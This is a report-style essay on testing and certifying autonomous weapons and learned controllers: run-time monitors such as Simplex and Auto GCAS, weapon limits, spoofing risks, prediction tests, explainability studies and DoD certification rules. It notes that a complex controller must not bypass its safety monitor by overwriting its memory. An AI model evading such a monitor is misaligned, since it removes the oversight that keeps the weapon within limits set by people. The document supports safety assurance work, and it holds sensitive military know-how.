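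A measurable substitute sometimes works. For example, a rule could stop a ship's gun from firing at anything slower than 500 metres a second. Airliners fly at about half that speed, so the rule would protect them even if the recogniser mistook one for a missile, as long as the radar measured its speed correctly. The rule would also stop the gun from firing at slower missiles, so a crew expecting those would have to switch the rule off.

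### A monitor for a controller nobody can verify

Run-time assurance does not require engineers to verify the complex software. A common version, the Simplex architecture, repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as a left turn.
2. The monitor reads the munition's position, speed and heading and predicts where the command would take it.
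3. The switching rule lets the command through if the backup could still keep the munition within its limits afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
4. The backup performs a simple manoeuvre, such as a steady turn back towards the middle of the area.

Engineers have to prove that the monitor's measurements are accurate to within a stated error and that the rule switches to the backup early enough. They also have to prove that the backup succeeds from every state in which it may take over. The complex controller must not be able to bypass the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory. If all this holds, the munition stays within its limits whatever the complex controller commands, so engineers don't have to prove anything about that controller.

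Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the proof therefore gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it after an update. This is a great advantage with learned software, since retraining can change any of its outputs. But they don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. If that controller kept steering towards the boundary, the munition would stay inside the area but spend its flight turning back.

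The Boeing 777 already uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes, however, that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

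The backup can also be hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore check the backup's plans during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance. The backup proposes a complete plan, and the monitor accepts it only if it is safe from start to finish. If a new plan fails, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 fighters, this provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands.

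*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach from control to perception. A simple, verified component might well detect an obstacle, but it is much harder to see how one could check whether a vehicle is civilian.

### How early the monitor must act

Suppose a munition flies straight at the edge of its permitted area at *v* = 50 m/s and can turn with a sideways acceleration of *a* = 5 m/s<sup>2</sup>. Its turning radius is *v*<sup>2</sup>/*a* = 500 m, so it travels another 500 m towards the edge before it is flying parallel to it. If the monitor and the controls need τ = 1 second to start the turn, and the measured position may be wrong by *e* = 20 m, the monitor has to act at a distance of

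*d* = *v*<sup>2</sup>/*a* + *v*τ + *e* = 500 + 50 + 20 = 570 m.

A munition 300 m from the edge and heading straight for it is still inside the area, but no command can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the smaller set of states from which the system can go on satisfying it. The monitor has to guard the smaller set, whose size depends strongly on speed and direction:

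| Approach to the edge | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Head-on at 50 m/s | 570 m |
| At an angle of 30° to the edge, 50 m/s | 112 m |
| Head-on at 50 m/s with a 10 m/s wind towards the edge | 747 m |
| Head-on at 100 m/s | 2,120 m |

The simplest rule would always turn the munition back 570 m from the edge. In a search area 5 km square, this leaves only about 60% of the area open to normal flight. A rule that accounts for heading wastes less space but gives engineers more to prove. Before each dive, the monitor must also check that the predicted impact point, the aiming error and the reach of the fragments all stay inside the area.

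All these distances come from a model of the munition's flight. If ice on the wings halves the available turning acceleration, the head-on distance grows from 570 m to 1,070 m, and the monitor acts 500 m too late. The proof is still correct for the model but no longer applies to the real munition.

### Fighter jets that override their pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses run-time assurance with a human pilot as the complex controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots can override it.

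Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as his instructor was telling him over the radio for the third time to recover.

By the end of trials in 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the pull-ups were independent, they would support a claim of 99.8% reliability at 95% confidence, but they probably weren't entirely independent, because there were about 16 per flight. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts one fewer of each. These cases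 are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many crashes it should have prevented and didn't.

Auto GCAS's limit is unusually easy to enforce, because the ground doesn't move and hitting it is always a mistake. The X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test autonomy software, faces harder tasks. In September 2023, a learned agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. These figures come from *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights.

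In later flights, agents flew more than 100 test points to test how well they evaded simulated missiles, according to Defence Industry Europe, and engineers recreated errors from the flights in simulation to correct them. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026), whose sensor tracked the target, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. Even if no attempt failed and all were independent, 27 successes would support a reliability claim of only about 89%. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its user.

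Test pilots ride in the X-62A so that they can disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist (2026). In effect, they act as the monitor and the backup. They can also react to dangers that nobody specified in advance, so a safe flight is evidence about the agent and the pilots together. Judging the agent alone requires knowing how often the pilots or the safety rules intervened. A loitering munition has no room for a safety pilot, and the software that replaces one can enforce only limits that engineers have already defined.

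### Limits built into a weapon

The limits that diplomats discussed in Geneva are easy or hard to enforce depending on what the weapon has to measure:

| Limit | What the weapon has to measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its position | Jammed or false satellite signals, unexpected wind |
| Duration | Time since launch | A clock fault or reset |
| Number of engagements | Strikes so far | Several weapons lose contact and count separately |
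| Target type | What kind of object it has found | Recogniser errors, decoys |
| Self-deactivation | Time, position or battery charge | A faulty fuze leaves a live warhead on the ground |

A target-type limit usually depends on the recogniser, so it is subject to the recogniser's errors. The other limits can make a weapon's effects more predictable without improving recognition. Suppose a munition wrongly attacks one in 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines, and the area it searches has 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and no targets. Over 100 km<sup>2</sup>, it examines 2,000 vehicles, and if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86%. Over 4 km<sup>2</sup>, it examines 80 vehicles, and the chance is about 8%.

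If the area does contain targets, and they are spread as evenly as the civilian vehicles, the smaller area contains fewer of both in the same proportion. The share of attacks that hit the right vehicle stays the same, but there will be fewer wrong attacks, and they can happen only in an area small enough for the crew to check shortly before launch. A short time limit helps keep that check up to date.

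Limiting the number of engagements is most useful against shared faults. If a force launches 100 munitions with the same faulty recogniser, a joint limit of ten strikes means at most ten can attack the wrong objects. The same limit also prevents a force with a good recogniser from destroying more than ten targets.

A joint limit is also hard to enforce under jamming, since the munitions need radio contact to count each other's strikes. The crew can avoid this problem by choosing ten munitions before launch that are authorised to strike and using the rest only to search. But if the enemy shoots down an authorised munition, the force loses one of its ten strikes.

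Self-deactivation has to work mechanically as well as in software. If 1% of fuzes fail to deactivate, 100 munitions that find no target leave an average of one live warhead behind. A proof about the software can't reduce this failure rate, which engineers have to measure by testing fuzes.

### When the weapon doesn't know where it is

An area limit is only as reliable as the position measurement. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database. Many munitions also use satellite navigation. If an enemy jams the signals, a munition can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but small sensor errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of about ½*bt*<sup>2</sup> after *t* seconds. With *b* = 0.01 m/s<sup>2</sup>, the error is 72 m after two minutes, 450 m after five and 1,800 m after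 ten.

The monitor can allow for this by adding the growing error to its margin. Five minutes after losing the signal, the munition from the earlier example would have to turn back 1,020 m from the edge instead of 570 m. After a little over ten minutes, the margin exceeds 2,500 m, the distance from the centre of the 5 km square to its sides, so the monitor can no longer guarantee a safe turn from anywhere in the area. The munition therefore has to ditch or destroy itself before then, while it is still certain to be inside.

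False signals are more dangerous than jamming, because the receiver may report a precise position that is wrong. If an enemy shifts the reported position by 3 km, the munition stays inside an area 3 km away from the one the officer chose. Engineers can compare the satellite position with data from the motion sensors, which makes a sudden jump easy to detect. But an enemy who shifts the signals slowly may keep the difference below the alarm threshold. The proof relies on an assumed maximum position error, so testers have to establish that figure by attacking the real receiver with jamming and false signals.

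## Measuring whether people can understand and predict the system

A boundary monitor can keep a munition inside its search area, but the people who launch and supervise it still have to foresee what it will attack there. Armed forces can test this better by having users predict what the weapon will do in new situations, and scoring their answers, than by asking them whether they understand it. Asking takes little effort but is unreliable, because people can feel sure about a system and be wrong about it.

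### The engineer, the commander and the operator

If a munition flies over a tank without attacking it, an engineer wants to know which part failed and may have weeks to find out. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that a lack of explainability hinders this kind of diagnosis. A commander planning tomorrow's mission needs to know in which conditions the munition misses tanks or attacks lorries, but not why, and may have an hour to find out. An operator watching a munition start its dive has a few seconds to judge whether that attack is a mistake.

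Information that helps one of these people may be useless to another. An engineer can use a log with thousands of internal values to find a fault, but no operator could read it during a dive. A warning light beside a doubtful target may help the operator, but the engineer can't learn the cause from it.

Engineers, commanders and operators therefore each need a different test. Testers can hide a fault in the software and time how long engineers take to find it. They can give commanders mission plans and ask what the weapon will do in each. They can replay recorded attacks to operators at full speed and count how many wrong attacks the operators stop, and how many correct ones they stop by mistake. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) treats users' grasp of a system's capabilities and limits as part of military readiness, which gives armed forces a reason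 to measure it before they deploy the weapon.

### Asking people to predict the weapon

For a prediction test, testers collect scenes from trials or simulations in which they know what the weapon did. They use only scenes the users have never seen, so nobody can answer from memory. A commander gets the weather forecast and an intelligence report, while an operator gets the live picture. Users then say what the weapon will do and how sure they are.

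The Brier score is the mean squared error of these stated probabilities:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the stated probability of an event in scene *i*, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

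For example, a classifier might be wrong half the time in snow and never elsewhere. Testers show three users 20 scenes, ten of them with snow, and ask how likely the classifier is to label the vehicle in each scene correctly. The classifier gets 15 scenes right and five snowy ones wrong.

| User | Answer on bare ground | Answer in snow | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the snow | 98% | 50% | 0.125 |
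| Knows only the average | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Always trusts the classifier | 98% | 98% | 0.240 |

For the user who always trusts the classifier, each correct label adds 0.02<sup>2</sup> = 0.0004 and each wrong one adds 0.98<sup>2</sup> = 0.9604, so the score is (15 × 0.0004 + 5 × 0.9604) / 20 = 0.240. Lower scores are better, and users get the lowest score on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect a score of 0.25 for saying so, but 0.48 for claiming 98%.

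Almost all of the best user's score of 0.125 comes from the snowy scenes, where nobody can tell which labels will be wrong. The score therefore reflects both the user's ignorance and the weapon's unpredictability. To separate them, testers can give the same scenes to an expert or a statistical model. If a crew scores 0.24 and the expert scores 0.125, better instruction could help. If both score 0.24, the problem is probably the weapon.

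The choice of scenes also matters. If only 2% of them had snow, the user who knows about the snow would score about 0.005 and the user who always trusts the classifier would score about 0.010, so both would look excellent. Testers therefore need many scenes near the weapon's limits. They also need more than 20 scenes. With ten snowy scenes, the trusting user would beat the knowledgeable one about 5% of the time, because the classifier would by chance make two mistakes or fewer.

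A wrong prediction is informative even if the weapon performed well. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends that testers look for unpredictable behaviour, not just bad behaviour. Commanders can plan around a failure they can foresee. But an unexpected success suggests that the testers have misunderstood how the weapon works, so their other predictions may be wrong too.

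### Recording what happened inside

The Department of Defense recommends building tools into the weapon that record its internal states, a method it calls cognitive instrumentation. These tools log sensor readings, the software's model of the weapon's surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. For the munition that ignored the tank, a blurred image would suggest a problem with the camera. If the image was sharp but the recogniser gave the tank a score of only 0.3, the training images may have lacked tanks of that kind. If the score was 0.9 but the software placed the tank outside the search area, the engineer should check the navigation system.

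These tools make the weapon more complex, take engineering time and can produce more data than anyone can analyse. The Department of Defense admits that they may also be insufficient for learned components. The log records the recogniser's score of 0.3 for the tank, but not the reason for it.

Porter and colleagues want recorders to run in exercises and missions as well as in tests, with a secure system for collecting and sharing the data. The recordings would also supply new scenes for prediction tests. But some programmes refused to let testers instrument their systems, in order to protect their algorithms, so a government should buy the rights to this data along with the rights to the code.

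### Models that people can read

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by building software that people can read. A trained person can check a radar hunter's signal library and see that a particular civil radar would match an entry. But Porter and colleagues note that systems built entirely from explicit rules usually perform worse than learned networks, and that a readable system can still be too complex for anyone to foresee its behaviour.

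One compromise is to use several small networks in sequence. One finds edges in the image, the next joins them into shapes, and another recognises an object from the arrangement of shapes. Testers can't interpret the individual networks, but they can inspect what passes between them and feed artificial inputs to each. They also have to test longer and longer parts of the chain, because a small error in one network can grow in the next.

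*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) examines whether using opaque models, which give up transparency for performance, is compatible with the law of armed conflict. According to the Asser Institute, their later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), proposes a guideline for balancing the two, since lower performance means more errors and lower explainability makes it harder to hold users legally accountable.

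A weapon that performs worse on average can still be the better one if crews can predict when it will fail. Suppose a readable recogniser causes six wrong attacks in 100 missions, all in the ten missions flown in fog. An opaque one causes only three, with no pattern that anyone can find. If crews stop flying in fog, the readable recogniser causes no wrong attacks in the other 90 missions, while the opaque one still causes 2.7 on average. But the force loses the ten missions in fog, and in a foggy country that may be too great a loss.

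The errors in this example follow a simple rule, which helps people predict them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study with 25 participants in which people formed better mental models of a system when it used fewer features, its errors were less random and the boundary between its decisions was simpler. Engineers can aim for these properties even in a learned recogniser.

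### Explaining a decision afterwards

When a model is too complex to read, engineers can use another program to explain its outputs. A simple method for an image recogniser covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the recogniser's score falls. If the score for "tank" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the program covers the gun, the recogniser seems to rely on the gun. If the score drops when the program covers the trees behind the tank, the recogniser has probably learned to rely on the background instead of the tank. Other methods look for the smallest change that would alter the output, such as a slightly shorter gun barrel.

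In the late 2010s, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, supported work on such methods through its Explainable AI programme. By 2020, Porter and colleagues saw promising progress, but they found that attempts to link parts of a network to features of an image were extremely labour-intensive and had mixed success. The methods also need large amounts of realistic data. If a weapon can fly closer to look at a doubtful object, stored images alone can't provide that data.

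An explanation is a simplified account of the model and can be wrong. For instance, the score may fall simply because a grey patch is an unusual sight. Explanations are often designed for operators as well as engineers, but operators usually lack the time engineers have to check them with further tests. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sketches a display for an officer guarding a camp. The display shows high confidence that the software has found moving people, low confidence about what they are doing, and the features behind this assessment. In the example, further information allows the officer to recognise them as children at play.

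This is a design scenario, so it doesn't show how officers would perform with such a display. Puscas (2022) warns in the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that explanation dashboards add complexity, which can compromise human control.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation may lead people to accept more correct outputs, reject more wrong ones, or both. If it merely makes them agree more often, their results will improve as long as the machine is usually right, but they will be no better at catching its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to report acceptance of correct outputs and rejection of wrong ones separately.

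In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) did this with software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI, but the paper does not describe them as soldiers. Each person checked 20 of the software's verdicts, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

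| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but only to barely above the 70% that someone would have scored by accepting every verdict unread. People with explanations also abandoned their own correct judgements far more often. The chatbot group even rated its own understanding slightly higher than the dashboard group did. The experiment was small, and Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included confident but wrong verdicts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a weapon. The direction of the effect is still worrying, especially since participants were auditing past incidents rather than stopping an attack in progress.

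Larger studies have found similar results. The 2025 review of explainable AI reports that Bansal and colleagues tested over 1,500 people and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did improve people's reliance on the advice overall, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell correct advice from incorrect.

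*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared AI advice that came with explanations with a method that combines independent human and AI judgements. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of 16 experimental conditions, which together covered 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. Among expert dermatologists, explanations brought no improvement over plain advice, while the independent method raised accuracy by three percentage points. An operator could identify a target before seeing the weapon's label, if there is time. The method did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, so it needs operators who can recognise the target themselves.

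Experiments with uncrewed vehicles are more encouraging. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a typical one, in which 73 students chose which of two vehicles to send on each of 150 missions, with advice from software. Displays in such experiments can show what the software proposes, why, and what will happen if the user agrees. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that these displays typically help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, though some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing. Earlier experiments by the group that ran the 73-student study found an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that showing the software's confidence did not improve accuracy.

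These explanations may have produced better results because users can check them. If the software recommends a vehicle because it will arrive sooner, a student can compare the routes on the map. A highlighted patch on a picture is much harder to check, because the operator still has to work out whether the object is a tank. If this is right, designers should show operators facts they can verify within seconds, such as the predicted impact point and the position of friendly troops.

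People also respond to what they hear about a system's test record. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point identify aircraft, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate, but they see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on a test record is sensible if the record is true and covers the situation at hand. The experiment doesn't show whether cadets would notice if the record didn't cover their situation.

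### Whether a well-tested black box is enough

Explanations often fail to help, so one alternative is to rely on test results. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that armed forces can responsibly use opaque systems because trust does not require transparency. Soldiers trust one another without seeing into one another's minds, and dog handlers learn to sense when a dog is likely to misbehave even though they can't explain everything it does. Wood thinks people can similarly come to trust an opaque system that works as intended under many test conditions, but he accepts that a fundamentally unpredictable weapon would be impermissible.

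*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a related case that experienced soldiers can apply their intuitive judgement to opaque systems. It adds that they must do so because a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss a morally important reason not to attack.

The comparison with dogs is weakest where it relies on familiarity. A handler works with the same dog for years, whereas a crew launches each loitering munition only once, and a software update can change the behaviour of the whole stock overnight. Crews can practise in a simulator, but the familiarity they gain is with the simulated weapon. Wood notes that familiarity may lead people to trust an animal without making them good at predicting it, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Testers should therefore measure a crew's "feel" for a weapon,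 and can do so with a prediction test.

Porter and colleagues argue that testers have to understand how a system makes decisions before they can draw conclusions about untested situations. Engineers can test an aircraft near the edges of its flight envelope and infer that it is safe in between because they know the aerodynamics. They have no comparable theory for a learned recogniser. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained on roads where the ground rises at the edge, such as roads with kerbs. The car may learn to look for the rise and pass every test on those roads, but it could then drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. More tests on similar roads would increase confidence in the car without revealing the flaw.

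This is a strong objection to relying on the test record alone, but it doesn't show that understanding is a safe substitute. Before the car reached the cliff, the engineers might well have said that they understood it and that it recognised the edge of the road. An explanation program might have corrected them or misled them further. Testers also have to check their understanding against new tests, and Porter and colleagues ask them to verify and validate their account of how the system decides.

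Much of the disagreement depends on how closely the weapon's use will resemble its tests. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over the open sea encounters relatively few kinds of objects, so a long test record could reasonably outweigh the lack of an explanation. For a munition that searches for vehicles around foreign towns, the test record covers only a small part of what it may encounter, so an opaque recogniser is much harder to justify, even if its average score is better.

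A stricter test could provide some evidence in such cases. Crews would learn the weapon's behaviour on farmland, then predict what it would do on a coast or in a suburb. If they still predicted an opaque weapon well, Wood's position would look stronger for that weapon. If their scores fell sharply, they would have learned only how the weapon behaves on farmland.

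## From test evidence to approval for use

By the end of a test programme, an army may have thousands of bench results, a simulation, a dozen live shots, a proof about the search boundary and prediction scores from several crews. Somebody then has to decide whether soldiers may use the weapon, and for what. An assurance case combines the evidence into one argument that reviewers can check. How thoroughly they check it depends on national rules, and they often work for the same ministry that wants the weapon.

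### An assurance case for a radar hunter

Suppose a manufacturer claims that, in desert terrain and by day, its munition engages only emitting radars. No number of trials can establish "only", so the assessors restate the claim as a rate: fewer than one search in 100 ends in an attack on anything else. They then list the sub-claims it depends on, the evidence for each, and the doubts that could defeat it (the details are invented):

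| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The munition stays over the chosen desert and stops before dark | A proof about the boundary monitor, tests of the clock | False satellite signals could shift the search over a town |
| It dives only at signals that match its library | 3,000 recorded signals from other transmitters, no false match | All the recordings come from one country |
| Anything that sends a matching signal is a radar | A survey of transmitters in similar deserts | The enemy may use decoys that copy a radar's pulses |
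| It hits the transmitter it dived at | 12 hits in 12 live shots | The radar's crew may switch it off during the dive |
| The munitions in the depot match the tested version | Software records | Somebody may have changed the signal library since |

Setting the argument out like this makes its gaps easier to see. At 95% confidence, 3,000 signals without a false match support a rate below one in 1,000 per signal. But if the munition receives 20 signals from other transmitters during each search, a rate of one in 1,000 would lead to a wrong attack in about 2% of searches, and the claim allows only 1%. The testers would need about 6,000 signals without a false match, and even then false matches alone could account for the whole 1%. The live shots provide weaker evidence, since 12 hits in 12 attempts support only a hit rate of at least 78%.

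Engineers can answer some doubts with more evidence, such as recordings from other countries, but if the receiver can't tell a good decoy from a radar, the manufacturer has to weaken the claim to "radars or decoys that imitate them". A buyer might accept this, because a decoy in the desert is hardly a civilian object, but should know that the enemy can use cheap decoys to draw expensive munitions. The engineers could also make the munition break off its dive when the radar stops transmitting. This would protect whatever else is nearby, but it would also let any radar crew stop an attack by switching off the radar.

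Doubts also add up. If the assessors are 98% sure of each of the five sub-claims, they may be only 90% sure of the whole claim, because it fails if any one sub-claim is false.

The claim has a flaw that no evidence in the table would reveal. Airport radars also emit, so a munition could satisfy the claim and still destroy one. The case needs a further claim that the radars are military, and whether that is true depends on the signal library and on the officer who chooses the search area.

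### Cases that only confirm

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that killed the crew. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

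Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that engineers can build this search into the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed in 2013 that engineers list the reasons a claim might be false and gain confidence in it only as they eliminate those reasons. The last column of the table above follows this approach.

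The reply works only if the list of doubts is good. A manufacturer that writes its own list has reason to include the doubts it can answer and leave out those it can't, such as the one about the airport. Leveson therefore seems right about how people tend to use these cases, but that is a better reason to have someone else fill in the last column than to abandon the format. Separate test reports would also have hidden the problem of the 20 signals.

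### Licensing a weapon for named tasks

An approval can be limited to the uses that the test evidence supports. A private pilot may fly a light aircraft in clear weather, but needs another rating to fly in cloud and a separate one for each type of airliner. Task-based certification treats a weapon the same way. The radar hunter's licence might cover attacks on six listed types of air-defence radar, over desert, by day, for up to two hours, with one software version and a trained crew. Using it near a coast, where ships carry their own radars, would require further tests but not a repeat of the desert ones.

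The army can thus use the weapon for the tasks it has tested while it works on others. But a weapon is harder to certify than a pilot. An examiner can infer a lot from a short flight, because a person who handles one crosswind well can usually handle another. A recogniser that passes on sand may fail on gravel, so it needs many more tests per task. Pilots also tend to notice when they are flying into cloud, whereas a recogniser may not detect that conditions have changed from those it was tested in.

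A weapon licensed for each of two tasks may still fail when it has to do both at once. For example, a munition may have passed tests of staying inside its area and tests of evading missiles, yet a hard evasive turn near the boundary could carry it outside. Testers have to examine such combinations as separate tasks.

In 2019 Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to the meaningful human control over each attack that many campaigners want. She argued that requiring such control overrates people, who make many mistakes when identifying targets quickly. Under her proposal, humans would remain responsible for approving targets, and would certify a weapon that identifies targets by itself only if rigorous tests showed that it did better than people in similar circumstances.

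This standard has the advantage of comparing the weapon with a real alternative instead of with perfection, but applying it takes a lot of testing. If people misidentify 5% of targets and the weapon 3%, testers need to run each through about 1,500 separate scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average error rate also doesn't reflect the risk that every copy of the weapon makes the same mistake on the same day. Even a weapon that identifies tanks better than any soldier can't judge whether destroying one is worth the harm to people nearby.

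### Why aviation rules fit learned software badly

Civil regulators require that a failure that could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, usually less than once in a billion flight hours. As Butler and Finelli showed, nobody can demonstrate this by testing, so regulators also examine how engineers wrote the software. Under the main standard, DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's result.

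With a learned recogniser, an inspector can't trace a requirement such as "recognise a tank" to the particular weights, among millions, that implement it. The code that runs the network consists largely of loops that multiply and add, so a single photograph may exercise nearly all of it. A recogniser that labels every ambulance as a tank could therefore still achieve almost complete code coverage in testing.

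SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. The approach shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Developers define the conditions of use, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, and freeze the model before approval. The European aviation regulator EASA issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists a person or works alongside one, but left more autonomous systems, which would include autonomous weapons, for later.

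Civil and military aviation also differ in who certifies aircraft. A civil regulator is separate from both the manufacturer and the airline, although the American one delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Congressional investigators criticised this arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Armed forces usually certify their own aircraft and may accept more risk. Their airworthiness officials examine whether an aircraft can fly without endangering its crew or the people below, so a drone can meet all their criteria and still attack the wrong vehicle.

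### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a procedure specifically for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the revision left the core unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development.

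Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plan and a preliminary legal review, since there is little to test yet. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three need test results, a full legal review and evidence that operators will have suitable training and controls.

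Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems, such as a ship's gun, are also exempt if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. A new munition that finds and attacks radars on its own would still need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, if the military need is urgent.

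Testing has to show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences. The directive bases the required reliability on the harm that an unintended attack could do, but gives no number. Officials must judge whether three trials are enough or 299 are needed, and outsiders can rarely examine their judgement. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported mainly on the Pentagon's silence about these reviews.

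### Operational testing and safety boards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) later set more detailed rules for the tests. Developers and testers share one test set so that both can check the same results. Testers withhold a second set so that developers cannot tune the recogniser to it. The withheld set has no examples in common with the developer's data, represents realistic missions, and includes unfamiliar and misleading cases.

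The manual also gives testers access to material that manufacturers have often withheld. The programme manager must provide the training data and trained models, and contracts should also cover the training methods. Test plans must explain how the test data differ from the training data and how well they represent the conditions of use. Testers must also take into account that training twice on the same data can produce different models.

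The manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, across the operating envelope and when the system leaves it, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. It doesn't prescribe a method, but testers could use scored predictions of the kind described earlier.

The manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, is a common way to train agents for air combat. The Department of Defense's most detailed test procedures are therefore for recognisers trained on labelled images, and the manual has none for agents that learn tactics through reinforcement learning.

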